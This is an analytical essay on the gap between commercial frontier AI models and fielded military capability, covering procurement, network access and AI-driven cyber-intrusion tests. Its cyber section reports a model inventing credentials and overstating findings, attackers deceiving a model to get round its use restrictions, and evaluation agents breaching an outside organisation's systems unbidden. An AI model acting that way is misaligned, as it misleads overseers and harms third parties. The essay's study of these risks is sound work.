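# How large the gap is between general-purpose AI and fielded military capability

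## The steps between a commercial model and a military effect, and the two views of their size

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models for the commercial market, and armed forces have begun to buy and use them. These models can draft letters, write software and summarise documents. A military wants more specific capabilities, such as a faster way to sort targets or a drone that keeps flying when an enemy jams its radio. Analysts disagree about how much specialised work it takes to get from one to the other, and the answer affects relations between states as well as procurement. If the work takes years and rivals can see it happening, they have time to respond, and the visible part of the delay acts as a warning buffer. If it takes weeks, they may first learn of a new capability when someone uses it against them.

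A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as Anthropic's Claude or the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. It can do many tasks without being rebuilt for each. A fielded capability is a system that ordinary military units have, have trained on and can use in operations. This requires more than a demonstration, in which a developer or a selected unit makes the system work under chosen conditions. A decisive effect is a further step, a military result large enough to settle a war or crisis, or to take away an opponent's ability to resist or retaliate.

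Developers have built drone software that combines camera images with language-based reasoning, but it remains largely confined to simulations and demonstrations, according to Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting and command software, built by Palantir, has been fielded. It sped up targeting in the war with Iran, where US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the research organisation GovAI, judges that this pace brought no strategic success. The number of targets struck can rise greatly without changing the outcome of a war.

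### From a model to a fielded system

The specialised work falls into a handful of conversion steps: access, adaptation, integration, testing, doctrine and training, and, for machines, production.

Before soldiers can use a model for real work, the military must first allow it onto its networks. In the United States, this requires a formal security approval called an authority to operate. According to The Cipher Brief, Anthropic was the first AI company to put frontier models on classified US government networks, and a $200 million contract formalised this position in July 2025. Anthropic then refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Access therefore depends on the seller as well as the military, and it can become uncertain even after both have agreed to it.

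Adaptation means fitting the model to military tasks, largely by training it on military data, and a company with an excellent model may still lack suitable data. The US Army set up Project Linchpin to supply its programmes with trustworthy AI, and in 2024 the project's manager described the data available for training as scattered, unlabelled and in poor condition.

Integration here means connecting a model to military data feeds, software and weapons. The best-known case is the addition of Claude to Maven, which had relied mainly on computer vision, an older and narrower kind of AI that recognises objects in images. An official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, said the number of targets processed each day rose from fewer than 100 to 1,000 with computer vision, and then to 5,000 once Claude had streamlined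 the operators' work. These figures come from one official and do not measure how many targets were correctly chosen.

The next step is testing. The US Navy gave Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract in 2012 for the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter for surveillance and targeting support. It first flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. The aircraft carried no frontier model, but it shows that approval for operations can come years after a first flight.

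Doctrine is a military's settled account of how its units fight, and units learn it through training. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthi movement in Yemen, the captain of one warship put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about relying on it in combat. Steckler, who heard the story from a defence official, blames the lack of doctrine and training for new systems. Whatever the captain's exact reasons, the update did not improve the ship's ability to fight while it remained uninstalled.

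Physical machines must also be manufactured. The Pentagon's Replicator initiative, which began in 2023, was meant to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By its deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Two officials who worked on it told Steckler that procurement hurdles were a key cause of the shortfall, and Steckler also cites the weakness of American manufacturing. Decision-support software, which sorts information and proposes options but leaves decisions to people, needs almost no manufacturing, although it still needs data centres to run in.

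### Adding up the time

The conversion gap for a given use is the time needed to complete the remaining conversion steps. It often begins with an access lag, the time between a model's public release and its availability on military networks. The rest can be estimated simply by adding the times of steps that depend on each other, counting only the longest of any steps that can run in parallel, and counting any step finished in advance as zero.

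In an example where every number is invented, an army wants a language model to sort its intelligence reports. Access takes 4 months. Once the model is on the network, two teams can work at the same time, one adapting it in 3 months and the other integrating it in 5. Testing takes 4 months and can start only after both teams finish. Training the analysts takes 6 months and can run alongside the tests.

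gap = 4 + max(3, 5) + max(4, 6) = 15 months

Adding up every step would have given 22 months. The difference matters when someone claims to have sped up one step. If a tool cuts adaptation from 3 months to a day, the army still waits 15 months, because integration overlaps with adaptation and still takes 5 months. If the tool cuts integration from 5 months to 1, the gap shrinks by only 2 months, to 13, because adaptation still takes 3 months.

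Now suppose that the company releases a better model a year after the first went into service. The network approval still holds, the connections exist and the analysts know the software. The army needs only one month to adapt the new model and two to test it, so the gap falls from 15 months to 3. A rival that studied only the first purchase would greatly overestimate the time needed for the second.

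The sum of the steps is better read as a minimum than as a forecast, because real tests fail and engineers have to return to an earlier step, as happened over the years with Fire Scout. A finished step may also have to be repeated, since a new AI model may behave differently enough to need new tests or new habits among its users. In war, commanders may shorten some steps and skip others that they would insist on in peacetime. The conversion gap for AI therefore varies with the use and the circumstances, and a figure for it means little unless both are given.

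### The view that frontier models are military capability in themselves

On one view, the capability view, most of these steps are short or soon will be, at least where it matters. The argument below combines points from several writers, none of whom defends all of it.

- Premise 1: General competence carries over. A model that reasons and programs well on civilian tasks will do well on military tasks that call for the same skills.
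- Premise 2: Cyber skill needs little conversion, because a working means of breaking into a computer is already most of a weapon.
- Premise 3: AI can do much of the remaining conversion work itself.
- Premise 4: A sufficient lead in AI may yield, suddenly, a weapon with decisive effect.
- Conclusion: The state with the best frontier models has military capability already, or will have it so soon afterwards that rivals get little time to react.

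The first two premises gained most of their present support in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic did not build the model for hacking. Small Wars Journal (2026) observed that the behaviour came from a general system capable of the sequencing and problem-solving that real intrusions depend on. Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI—and Global Security*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, stressed that the skill had developed without direction from the company's engineers. *Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a list of lessons by the editors of Small Wars Journal, described AI as moving from productivity tool to national security asset.

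The first premise also has support outside hacking. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the civilian and military applications of AI are so deeply integrated, and often so alike in function, that traditional arms control cannot separate them. They are explaining why verification is hard, but their argument also implies that a civilian AI product may be closer to military use than a civilian reactor is to a bomb.

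Krishnan (2026), a US Navy Reserve intelligence officer who studies AI-enabled hacking at Harvard, takes the cyber premise furthest in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*. He points out that earlier cyber weapons of this quality came from state intelligence agencies and took years or decades to spread, whereas Mythos came from a commercial product plan. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could ask it in the evening for a way into a system and have a working one by morning. Krishnan compares Mythos to the atomic bomb in coercive power, though not in destructiveness. He published nine days after the announcement and relied heavily on Anthropic's own account, and his step from exploits to coercion is an argument by analogy. His narrower point is stronger. Very few conversion steps seem to be left for this use, and the main one is access, which Anthropic controlled by giving the model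 to some fifty companies for defensive work while most governments waited.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the premise that AI can do the conversion work. Dan Hendrycks is a prominent advocate of AI safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They see it more as a way to accelerate all later military innovation than as another weapon, and think a state that alone possessed it might have an advantage over its rivals like that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs. Miles Brundage, in the volume with Kreps, forecasts that AI will be capable of most economically valuable computer-based work by 2027. If he is right, AI could do much of the adaptation and integration, which is largely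 programming.

Hendrycks and colleagues also sort the possible weapons by consequence. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, for instance with a new generation of drones or a cyber weapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn nuclear deterrence. Their candidates include sensors that reveal submarines, AI that locates every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defence that stops any retaliation. From these possibilities they derive a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance by cyberattack or, if need be, by bombing data centres. The conversion gap matters here because a state that expected years of visible weapon-building after a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to strike the data centre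 first.

The best-known phrase for the fourth premise comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a subcommittee of the US Senate in March 2025 what might follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI with human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. His five problems were these:

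1. Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly produce a decisive weapon, such as a cyber capability good enough to disable an opponent's means of striking back in kind.
2. Systemic shifts. AGI might change the basic contests of warfare, such as hiding against finding or precision against mass, and so favour the states that adopt it best.
3. Empowered nonexperts. AGI might talk people without expertise through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
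4. Artificial entities. AGI might become autonomous enough to count as an actor in its own right, perhaps beyond human control.
5. Instability. The race for AGI might itself bring on a conflict, because governments act on what they believe a rival is about to obtain.

People who cite Mitre's testimony about a wonder weapon often leave out the word "might". They also overlook Mitre's remark, in discussing systemic shifts, that the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more in the history of military innovation than being first to the breakthrough. In the video statement that RAND published with the testimony, Mitre urged the government to look for potential pathways to a wonder weapon, and said that doing so would require enough computing power, the right networks and operators with access to the technology.

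Hendrycks and colleagues similarly concede that how fast a country could build a complete missile defence might depend on its existing industrial capacity, even if a superintelligence supplied the technical plan. They note that Britain introduced the first tanks in the First World War, but Germany surpassed it in the Second by adopting them systematically. In its most careful form, the capability view therefore allows for long conversion steps when something large must be built, and its strongest claims are about software.

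### The view that the bottlenecks dominate

The opposing view, the bottleneck view, starts from the organisations that have to use the technology.

- Premise 1: The model is a small part of a working military system.
- Premise 2: The scarce inputs are data, integration, tests and organisation, and a better model does not supply them.
- Premise 3: Opponents adapt, both while the conversion is going on and after it.
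- Conclusion: Capability arrives long after the model does, a short lead in models says little about who will fight better, and decisive effects will be rare.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) write in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI is not itself a weapon but supports decisions or automates a function. They argue that because the system around it can kill people or fail those who depend on it, a general-purpose model inside that system has to meet the safety thresholds that engineers have long applied to defence equipment. This is a claim about what militaries ought to require, and a government in a hurry can require less. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, makes a related point from practice in an interview with The Cipher Brief. He says the Pentagon's greatest obstacle is getting from a prototype to trusted operational use, which takes clean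 data, secure places to run the software, clear authorities and connections to systems that were not designed for AI.

Steckler's paper of August 2026 is the fullest defence of the second premise. He sorts the barriers to military AI into eight kinds: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucratic processes, political obstacles, industrial challenges, testing, the difficulty of fitting new tools into units, and human oversight. A better model directly reduces only the technical problems, and only partly, since a small drone has little room for the computing hardware that a large model needs. Steckler draws on two scholars of innovation, Michael Horowitz and Jeffrey Ding. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues that the speed of adoption depends on organisational change as well as money. Ding, a political scientist, argues that advantage goes to states that can spread a technology,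 not merely invent it.

A week after Hendrycks and colleagues published their strategy, the policy writer Leicht offered an economic version of the same premise in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. More than a year before Mythos, he tentatively suggested that progress on general AI has much less military than commercial value, because a business can tolerate an agent that is only fairly reliable and a military operation often cannot. As evidence, he noted that the US defence secretary was then describing the immediate value of AI in terms of data analytics. The use of Claude in Maven is also a kind of data analytics, but its scale makes his description of military use as "marginal" look dated. His point about reliability still holds for uses where a single error can kill the wrong people.

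The main statement on adaptation by opponents is Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, expects every innovation to draw a counter-innovation and doubts that even a battlefield victory would bring the political result the victor wanted. James Fearon, in the volume with Kreps, doubts that AGI could make possible a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody could rehearse such a strike in real conditions and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons at random. Both assume AGI for the sake of argument, so a better model would not by itself refute them.

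Some assessments put Chinese open-source models three to six months behind the best American ones. The Cipher Brief argues that if armed forces need years to absorb AI, that lead means almost nothing on the battlefield, and a country with weaker models could come out ahead by absorbing them faster. The article gives no measurement to support "years", and one would be hard to produce for the reasons given in the arithmetic above. An army with approved networks and trained users might take in each new model within months, in which case a three-month lead would matter.

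Each side concedes something to the other. Weisiger calls cyberspace the most plausible place for AGI to outperform people by a wide margin, though he thinks fighting better there would still fall far short of leaving an enemy defenceless. Steckler accepts that software is simpler to build and spread than drones, and that a total war with an equal opponent would lower most, but not all, of the barriers.

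The two views also differ in subject. Hendrycks and colleagues write about a future superintelligence and Steckler about the US forces of 2026, and both could be right about their own subject. They disagree most about how much AI could speed up the conversion steps by doing some of the work. Faster programming shortens the gap only if programming causes the delay. If the delay comes from test ranges, crews or factories, an AI that writes perfect code overnight would barely change the fielding date, unless it also found a way to need fewer tests or crews, or a design that existing factories can already make.

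## Cyber operations, where the model does most of the work

Cyber operations are the strongest case for a small conversion gap, because programming causes much of the delay. To get into a computer network, an attacker has to find a weakness in its software or set-up, write code that exploits it, and work from machine to machine until the operation reaches its goal. A frontier model can already write code, and the target consists of code too. Nobody has to build a factory or train a pilot, and copying a working tool costs almost nothing. A model can also try an attack on a test machine, get the result at once, and try again, while drone engineers have to wait for the next flight.

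Civilian skill carries over unusually well to cyber operations, because a programmer looking for bugs to fix and an intruder looking for bugs to exploit read the same code and need much the same knowledge. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model can use that knowledge to complete an intrusion, and the British government has run the most informative public ones.

### Attacks on simulated networks

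The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous skills. In its simpler exercises, a model must exploit one weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Real intrusions chain dozens of steps together, so the institute also built cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model can attempt a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. It told the model to attack, gave it network access and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was the first model to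 complete the attack, in 3 of its 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint, or version, of the same model. The table gives these results along with later ones.

| Reported | Model | Range | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
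| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11, with a twelfth cut short by a technical fault |
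| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With only ten runs, chance would produce a difference at least as large as 3 against 6 more than a third of the time, even if the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview were equally good. The result on Cooling Tower, a range centred on operational technology (the computers that control physical machinery), makes a real improvement more likely, because the earlier checkpoint had never finished it.

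Zero Energy is a much harder test. It represents a company that does sensitive commercial research, and its builders planted no route for an attacker to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models received a goal and administrator control of the research part of the network, but no hints. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The five hours in that title refers to the fastest run.

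AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Using data from METR, a research non-profit, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering. The similar rates fit the claim that models get better at hacking as they get better at programming in general, though companies could also have trained their models for both. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the cyber trend by a wide margin, but the exact margin is unknown because Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time.

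### What a simulated range leaves out

No one defended the two earlier ranges, and models were not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team watched the network or responded to what the models did. Its designers had switched off one of Windows' protective features, which ran badly in the simulation. The range also had no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment found in a working organisation. The institute had also disabled the safeguards that limit how much OpenAI's models help with hacking.

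A set-up error also gave the models access to internal systems from the start, although they had no login credentials. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the researchers as calling this "a position of assumed compromise". The test is therefore good evidence of what a model can do inside a network, but poor evidence of whether it can get into one from outside.

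Some of the omissions made the test harder than reality. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence authority, notes in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that many live networks may be less secure than the simulated one. He warns that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Help Net Security reports that he still thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a skilled human attacker, though a military would probably use them that way.

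### Intrusions into real networks

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

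The company estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from exploration to attack and choosing which data to take. In one sequence the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The group relied mostly on freely available tools, and most of its own programming went into connecting them to the model, so its main conversion step, in this report's terms, was integration. But the model often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

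Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and it can see only how people use its own products. The campaign took place more than half a year before Mythos Preview, so it is weak evidence of what models can now do. It is better evidence of how a state organises such work, and it shows that a state's hackers could get a frontier model without military procurement. They opened accounts and misled the model about the purpose of the tasks. Models have also entered real networks without being told to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) refers to a July 2026 incident in which agents in a cyber evaluation compromised an outside organisation's systems.

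### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI published *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 to announce that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It was the first model the company had placed there, seven months after it first treated a model as "High", the level below. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, defines the level by two conditions, either of which is enough:

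- With suitable tools, the model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- The model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's list of risks at this level includes a catastrophe in which one actor hacks military or industrial systems. Its evidence for the designation mostly concerned the first condition. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. The Zero Energy result, three months later, provides evidence on the second condition, but only from a simulation.

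The designation is a seller's judgement of its own product, although it brought the seller costs and delays. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing firm Irregular, gives an outside comparison on real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of Irregular's "Hard" challenges, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top tier, "Elite".

"Critical" is also a risk level in a company's safety rules, and it describes skill at breaking into computer systems. A model could meet both conditions without giving a commander a way to silence a particular radar at a particular hour. In practice, the designation lengthened the access step for most customers. OpenAI gave Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them next to users working on defence.

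### The claim that Mythos is a strategic capability

Goldstein argues that Mythos Preview has fundamentally changed the balance between attack and defence. He reasons that attackers need to succeed only once, and that the software in power plants and water systems often goes years without an update because operators fear that updating it will cause other failures. He also reports Anthropic's statement that 99% of the previously unknown flaws Mythos had found were still unfixed on the day of the announcement.

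The number of open flaws is a poor measure of power. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* notes that attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6% of discovered vulnerabilities. One reason is that exploitation takes scarce expert labour, which Mythos partly replaces, so the percentage may rise. Within days of the announcement, Goldstein described Mythos as perhaps the most devastating cyberweapon in history. That went well beyond the evidence from the same month, when Mythos finished 3 runs in 10 on a weakly defended network. The description would be easier to defend for the models that solved Zero Energy, though the lack of a security team in that test still leaves a large doubt.

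Krishnan's comparison with the atomic bomb has a different weakness. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, while Anthropic's lead lasted about five months before OpenAI had a model that did better on harder tests. AISI found that one recent open-weight model, which anyone can download, trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, and Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

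Cyber weapons are also harder to use for coercion than bombs. A state that proves it can shut down a rival's power grid shows the rival where to look for the vulnerability, and may lose the weapon as a result, whereas a bomb design still works after a public test. The state could instead rely on a general reputation for skill, like the one Anthropic's announcement created for Mythos, but then the rival cannot tell whether any particular threat is real.

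### From an intrusion to a military effect

A spy may achieve an operation's whole purpose by copying files from a company's network. But a commander usually wants a particular air-defence system, railway or supply database to stop working at a chosen time, which requires several things that the range tests did not examine.

Planners need intelligence on the target. A model inside a network can map its machines, and Anthropic's account describes Claude doing so at scale. But the model cannot easily learn from the network alone that an ordinary-looking logistics server is essential to an army, or that the army keeps paper copies of its records. In the Chinese campaign, people chose the targets.

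Attackers who prepare for a war must also keep their access until it starts. That may mean staying unnoticed for months or years, while any update or replaced machine can shut them out. The range tests scored models on completing an attack with no defenders watching, so they are weak evidence of patience or concealment. Anthropic did find signs that the Chinese group passed its access on to other teams for longer operations. But if a model can break in within 15 hours instead of months, a state could wait until the crisis to attack, at least where defences are weak, and would have less need to hide inside the network beforehand.

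Many of the most valuable military networks have no connection to the internet. Attackers have to carry the code in or hide it in equipment the target will buy, as with Stuxnet, which was discovered in 2010 and damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. AISI's testers skipped this step by giving the models network access. Isolation also cuts the code off from the model, which normally runs in a distant data centre. Unless the attackers can bring a smaller model along, the code has to work without further help on systems its makers may never have seen.

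Commanders want to know what an attack will damage, for how long, and what else will fail with it. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack that Western governments attribute to Russia disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's forces used. It also cut the remote connection to thousands of wind turbines in Germany. Engineers can reduce such surprises by rehearsing on a copy of the target, but they have to know the target well enough to build the copy. A model that wrongly reports success adds to the danger, because pilots relying on an enemy radar being disabled cannot check the claim themselves.

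The Viasat attack also shows why cyberattacks must be coordinated with other forces. It was well timed for the invasion but did not bring Russia a quick victory. Defenders restore or replace what they lose, so other forces usually have only a short time to exploit a cyberattack. Planners therefore have to schedule aircraft and troops around software that may fail on the day. A strike meant to disarm a nuclear power would leave almost no room for such failure, and AI tests on company networks give no reason to expect a cyberattack to be that reliable.

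### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos followed this reasoning, and AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a smaller exercise in which the institute's engineers had models search their own research platform for errors. Owners have an advantage in this search because they can give the model the source code and full access, test openly, and fix a flaw for every user of the program with a single repair.

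Fixing vulnerabilities is the slow part. According to Just Security, organisations usually take weeks to months to install a security update after its release, and schools, hospitals and utilities often lack the money for better defences or run old systems for which no update exists. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours. Defenders therefore gain most where a few large companies maintain the software and can update it for everyone, and least where operators cannot risk interrupting their systems.

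Some military systems are easier to defend than others. Armed forces can isolate networks and pay for security teams, but they also keep weapons in service for decades and cannot update a ship's combat software whenever they like. Stored cyber weapons become less dependable because a defender's model may find the flaws they exploit. An attacker with a strong model can replace a lost weapon sooner, but only while it keeps its access to the target. Attackers will probably gain an advantage just after a new model appears, and that advantage will shrink at a rate that depends on how fast defenders install repairs. Nobody has yet measured that rate against models as strong as Astra.

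### The conversion steps that remain

Cyber operations have no production stage, and they need little adaptation because the models already have the skill. Hackers can get access immediately by opening commercial accounts, as long as the company does not detect them. A state that relies on open-weight models waits roughly 4 to 7 months for equivalent skill but can then use the models without anyone's permission. Integration requires software that lets a model use tools, keep track of a long operation and request human approval. The Chinese group built this mostly from public components, and an experienced cyber unit could plausibly do the same in weeks or a few months. The unit may then be able to switch to a better model within days.

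Testing, training and preparing targets take longer, and armed forces do not publish their schedules, so any figure for the total time is an estimate. For spying on or disrupting ordinary networks, a state that already has skilled hackers probably faces a conversion gap of weeks to a few months with its first model and days to weeks with later ones. For planned damage to a well-defended military system, several months is optimistic, and years are plausible if the system is isolated. Most of that time goes on intelligence, entry and rehearsal, which a better model shortens only in part. War would shorten it further, since commanders would accept less certainty about the damage. Other states would see little of this work in war or peace, because it all happens on computers and in secret.

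## Getting a commercial model onto military networks

Hackers can use ordinary commercial accounts because they feed the model somebody else's data, but intelligence analysts may not paste their classified reports into a public website. The military therefore has to bring the model inside its own networks. This step is best documented in the United States, where the wait for access ranged from zero to almost nine months between 2024 and 2026.

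### What has to happen, in order

The military and the company first agree on a contract, which includes terms of use. Developers forbid some uses of their models that an armed force may want. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon has called itself since 2025, set out its position in an AI strategy issued by Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth on 9 January. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. A company whose rules are stricter than the law must then drop them or lose the military as a customer.

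The software then needs an authority to operate. Security officials examine where it will run, who can reach it and what it connects to, and one of them formally accepts the remaining risk. The approval covers a particular system in a particular setting, so a second office that wants the same model may have to start again. Hegseth's strategy is meant to reduce this repetition by having offices accept each other's approvals. It also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

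Approval also depends on the Impact Level of the data. Level 5 is the highest level for sensitive unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), and Levels 6 and 7 are for classified data. A model cleared only for Level 5 can help with logistics, policy drafts and travel forms, but it cannot read the classified intelligence that much military planning relies on.

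Because classified networks are cut off from the internet, engineers install a copy of the model in a data centre inside the network. Running it there takes advanced chips, which government facilities are short of. Joshua Marcuse of Google Public Sector claims in CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) that defence demand far exceeds even optimistic forecasts of government supply. He wants the Pentagon to use commercial data centres, a service Google sells, but Hegseth's strategy also promised substantial spending on computing power.

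A seller has less control over a model once it runs on an isolated military network. During the litigation over Anthropic, the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court still saw a risk, because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. A company in a dispute with its military customer can therefore refuse to provide the next version, but it would struggle to switch off the one already installed. The military would still have a working model, though without updates it would become outdated.

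Finally, people need accounts, which the Pentagon provides for unclassified work through GenAI.mil, a portal that opened in December 2025 to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It had more than 1.3 million users by early May (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*) and almost 1.7 million by 2 July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Marcuse calls them active users but gives no figure for how often they log in.

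A military account may also do less than its commercial equivalent. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let the official connect other programs to the models, build agents (software that carries out several steps by itself) or use a model inside an email inbox. Marcuse counts 100,000 custom agents built on the platform with simple tools, so the official probably meant more capable ones. This is one person's impression, but it shows why a model's arrival on a network is an incomplete measure of access.

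### The access lag in five cases

The access lag starts with a model's public release. For some cases below, the better-documented interval starts with an order, a promise or a contract instead, so the table gives the starting event for each case.

| Model and network | Starting event | Available | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 and 3.5, classified networks through Palantir | Public releases, March and June 2024 | Announced November 2024 | About 5 to 8 months |
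| Gemini, GenAI.mil | Order to launch the platform, October 2025 | December 2025 | 54 days |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Pentagon | Public release, 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | Same day |
| ChatGPT, GenAI.mil | Agreement with OpenAI, early February 2026 | 31 August 2026 | Nearly 7 months |
| Grok, GenAI.mil | Officials' promise that it would follow "soon", December 2025 | 31 August 2026 | Nearly 9 months |

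The two Gemini rows cover the same supplier before and after its platform opened. Google and the Pentagon took 54 days to build and open the platform, which was fast for a system meant to serve three million people. Once it was running, Google could offer a new model to the Pentagon and the public on the same day. Marcuse, a Google employee, called that unprecedented. His account is well informed but hardly neutral.

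ChatGPT and Grok, the model family from Elon Musk's company xAI, took far longer to join the platform than Gemini had, even though the platform already existed. The last stretch alone took about eight weeks longer than OpenAI expected in June, when it said ChatGPT would arrive in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). The public record does not explain the delay, which could have come from security review, building the military edition or the companies' own priorities. Practice would shorten only some of these delays.

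Announcements often come before users have access. Edwards wrote in May that GenAI.mil had already expanded to include xAI's models, but Vincent reported that users gained access to Grok only on 31 August. Edwards may have been describing an agreement or a limited trial. The November 2024 date in the first row is also an announcement date, so some users may have got Claude earlier or later.

These intervals don't measure how outdated the tools were, because a supplier that takes seven months to join may arrive with its newest model. Gemini was available on the same portal during the seven-month wait for ChatGPT, so the delay made little difference to an ordinary office worker. The wait mattered more on the classified side, where Anthropic was the only AI company with models until 2026.

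### The 30-day rule

Hegseth's January strategy set a target for the access lag. He wrote that the department could not work with models that were "months or years old" and told its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported that the office has since been renamed, with its programmes unchanged. The strategy made this speed a primary criterion in future purchases, so a company that withholds its newest model from the military for half a year should be at a disadvantage to one that does not.

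The rule covers only delivery and installation, so a unit could have the newest model within 30 days and spend the next year learning where it fails. The strategy also demands rapid updates "across all echelons", from headquarters down to small units, but sets no deadline for them. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not quite do what their users intend.

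Gemini 3.5 Flash is the only case in the table that clearly met the rule, with 30 days to spare. It had the advantages of an approved supplier, an existing platform and unclassified work. ChatGPT and Grok did not strictly violate the rule, because it covers new models and they came from new suppliers. But a supplier that has not completed the access step cannot deliver anything within 30 days, regardless of its contract. The rule therefore works best for suppliers that already have access, and the Pentagon can extend the benefit only by giving more suppliers access in advance.

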